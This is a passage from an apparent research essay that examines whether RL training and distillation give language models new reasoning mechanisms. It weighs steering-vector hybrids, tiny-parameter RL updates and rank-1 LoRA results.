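The hybrid consults the reasoning model at every token, and disagreement between the two models is itself valuable information. Suppose the base model is about to write "40", which has a probability of 50%, while the correct "42" has 45%, and the RL-trained model prefers "42". A vector for performing calculations contains nothing about the number 42, but any push that makes "40" slightly less likely relative to "42" produces the right answer. The hybrid leaves the base model alone where the two models agree, so steering has few chances to spoil a good step.

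This would help most with RL-trained models, because their preferred tokens usually rank just below the base model's first choice. *Sparse but Critical* found them among the base model's top three in most positions where the models diverged. On AIME 2025, replacing an average of 13 tokens per response, or 1.5%, with those of the SimpleRL model raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from about 5% to over 14%, while the SimpleRL model scored 12.7%. This procedure used no steering vectors or categories, so a hybrid steered at 5% to 12% of its tokens could be getting much of its benefit from the choice of which tokens to steer. A useful baseline is to use the base model's second-ranked token wherever the two models disagree.

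To favor "42" at the right moment, the RL-trained model must also have done the calculation. The hybrid's "when" signal therefore includes some of the reasoning model's ability to solve the problem, so high recovery does not show that the signal is only a rule for choosing the next kind of step.

*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) froze the model's weights and used RL to train only steering vectors, which were the same at every token. The steered models matched the mathematics performance of fully RL-trained models. Because the vectors don't change between tokens and no reasoning model is used during generation, the original model's own computations must determine when to calculate or check.

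Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one such vector at a time to see what each layer contributes. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap to full RL training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. Its largest effect was on the first token of the answer, where it made "To" more likely, as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full RL training.

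The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the preferred opening was "Step". Vectors at earlier layers also worked in other ways. In the Qwen model, the vector at the second-to-last layer acted mainly through the MLP and favoured line breaks, code comment markers and words that describe a process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". Some of the gain may come from steadier word choice, because the researchers sampled tokens in proportion to their probability. When the model always took its most likely token, several single-layer vectors did as well as vectors at every layer.

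A good opening could also explain part of what the hybrids recover. Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model only the question, but told the reasoning models to reason step by step. Steering may therefore help the base model in ways that a better prompt would have. The difference in prompts probably matters little for Qwen2.5-32B, since the earlier version of the paper used a step-by-step prompt and reported similar base scores of 59.4% and 63.4%. The smaller models may depend more on the prompt.

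The results with constant vectors show that a large part of RL's gain does not require a learned rule for choosing among kinds of step. RL could still teach timing, because later layers can respond to the same vector differently in different contexts. The evidence is stronger for the other half of the claim, that RL relies on behaviour the base model can already produce.

The number of parameters that RL needs points the same way. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, update each weight matrix W as follows:

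W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ) Vᵀ

The matrices U, S and V describe the main directions in which W already acts, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many weight matrices can share. On GSM8K, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120, while SFT reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model must absorb under each method. If a model makes four attempts at a question and each is marked right or wrong, the rewards contain at most four bits of information, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce every word of a solution.

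Training only 13 parameters leaves little room for a new mechanism, so RL must be using what the model already has. But in the same study's other setup, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, so much of the jump from 76% probably came from learning the answer format. The result on harder problems is more informative. Training 196 parameters kept 87% of the average gain from full RL training on six benchmarks. The model had already been trained to follow instructions, though. The SFT runs also imitated ready-made solutions rather than long traces from a reasoning model, so the results are weaker evidence about distillation than about RL. In image generation, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) similarly found that a more flexible update of the same size improved on steering vectors after SFT but not after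 RL.

### Does distillation teach new mechanisms?

The case for new mechanisms rests on the distilled hybrids' failure, but a hybrid can fail for other reasons. Venhoff and colleagues grant that low recovery may mean their steering vectors were too weak to bring out an ability the base model has. They argue indirectly against this, reasoning that the difference in recovery must lie in what the vectors can induce in the base model, because the distilled and RL-trained models perform about equally well and their categories received similar grades.

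But the grades measure how well the SAE sorts whole sentences, while the hybrid uses it to classify single tokens. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, 82% of the steered positions were classified as restating the problem and another 17% as "metacognitive markers". Most of a mathematics solution is not restatement, so the classifier seems to assign that category far too often. The same classifier labelled the training examples, so the restatement vector must have been trained on many different kinds of step. With ORZ-32B, the most common category accounted for only 37% of steered positions. Misclassification can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 14B model was one of the two distilled models with meaningful recovery.

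The training text may also have put the distilled models at a disadvantage. The researchers cut off each solution at 2,048 tokens. Hu and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes about 4,000 tokens per problem on MATH-500, so the vectors for distilled models may rarely have been trained on the later parts of a solution, where a model checks its result and stops. Distilled models also differ from their base models in style, and a vector can lower its loss by producing openings such as "Okay, so" without helping to solve the problem.

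The results by size are also hard to interpret. Recovery rises from almost nothing at 1.5B and 8B to between 15% and 20% at 14B and 32B. Larger base models may already have more of the behaviours that R1's traces demonstrate, in which case distillation would add less. But the two smaller pairs start from Qwen2.5-Math and Llama, while the two larger ones start from the general Qwen2.5.

The result for the 1.5B pair is also imprecise. In the earlier version of the paper, the base model scored 66.2% on MATH-500 and the distilled model 78.6%, a gap of only 12.4 points. A chance difference of three points in the hybrid's score would change the recovery by 24 percentage points. The gap for the Llama pair was 52 points, so its near-zero recovery is much better established.

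The rank-1 LoRA that Ward, Riechers and Shai trained on R1's traces raises a more basic doubt, because it recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning through very simple changes. Each change pushes in one fixed direction, with a strength set at each token, much like the steering in a hybrid. But the LoRA makes 448 of these changes across all 64 layers, while a hybrid uses at most 15 vectors at one layer.

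The distilled hybrids could therefore have failed because they intervene in too few places. This comparison is limited, though, because the starting model had already been trained to follow instructions, and 448 additions that feed into one another can form a new computation. Building hybrids with vectors at several layers for both an RL-trained and a distilled model would show whether the difference in recovery shrinks.

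### New mechanisms and old representations

Distillation can add new mechanisms while reusing the base model's representations, such as the backtracking direction in base Llama. Venhoff and colleagues count a base model as having a mechanism only if a steering vector can make it carry out that kind of step, and steering with the backtracking direction does not make base Llama backtrack. Links like those that transcoder adapters revealed in a distilled Qwen model could supply the missing mechanism.

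Both studies also cover Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and in both the base model barely responded to steering. The backtracking direction was only an average of activations, but the hybrid experiment's vectors were optimised to make the base model write like the distilled one. Since these vectors also had little effect, the base model's lack of response is less likely to be due to a badly chosen direction.

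But the hybrid's accuracy measures backtracking only indirectly. For this pair, the hybrid most often used the categories for restating the question and calculating, although the distilled model's categories also include self-checking. A direct test of the two findings against each other would be to apply only the self-checking vector to base Llama and count how often it corrects a planted mistake. If the base model corrected the mistakes, distillation would have taught the distilled model when to check its work, as Venhoff and colleagues believe RL does.
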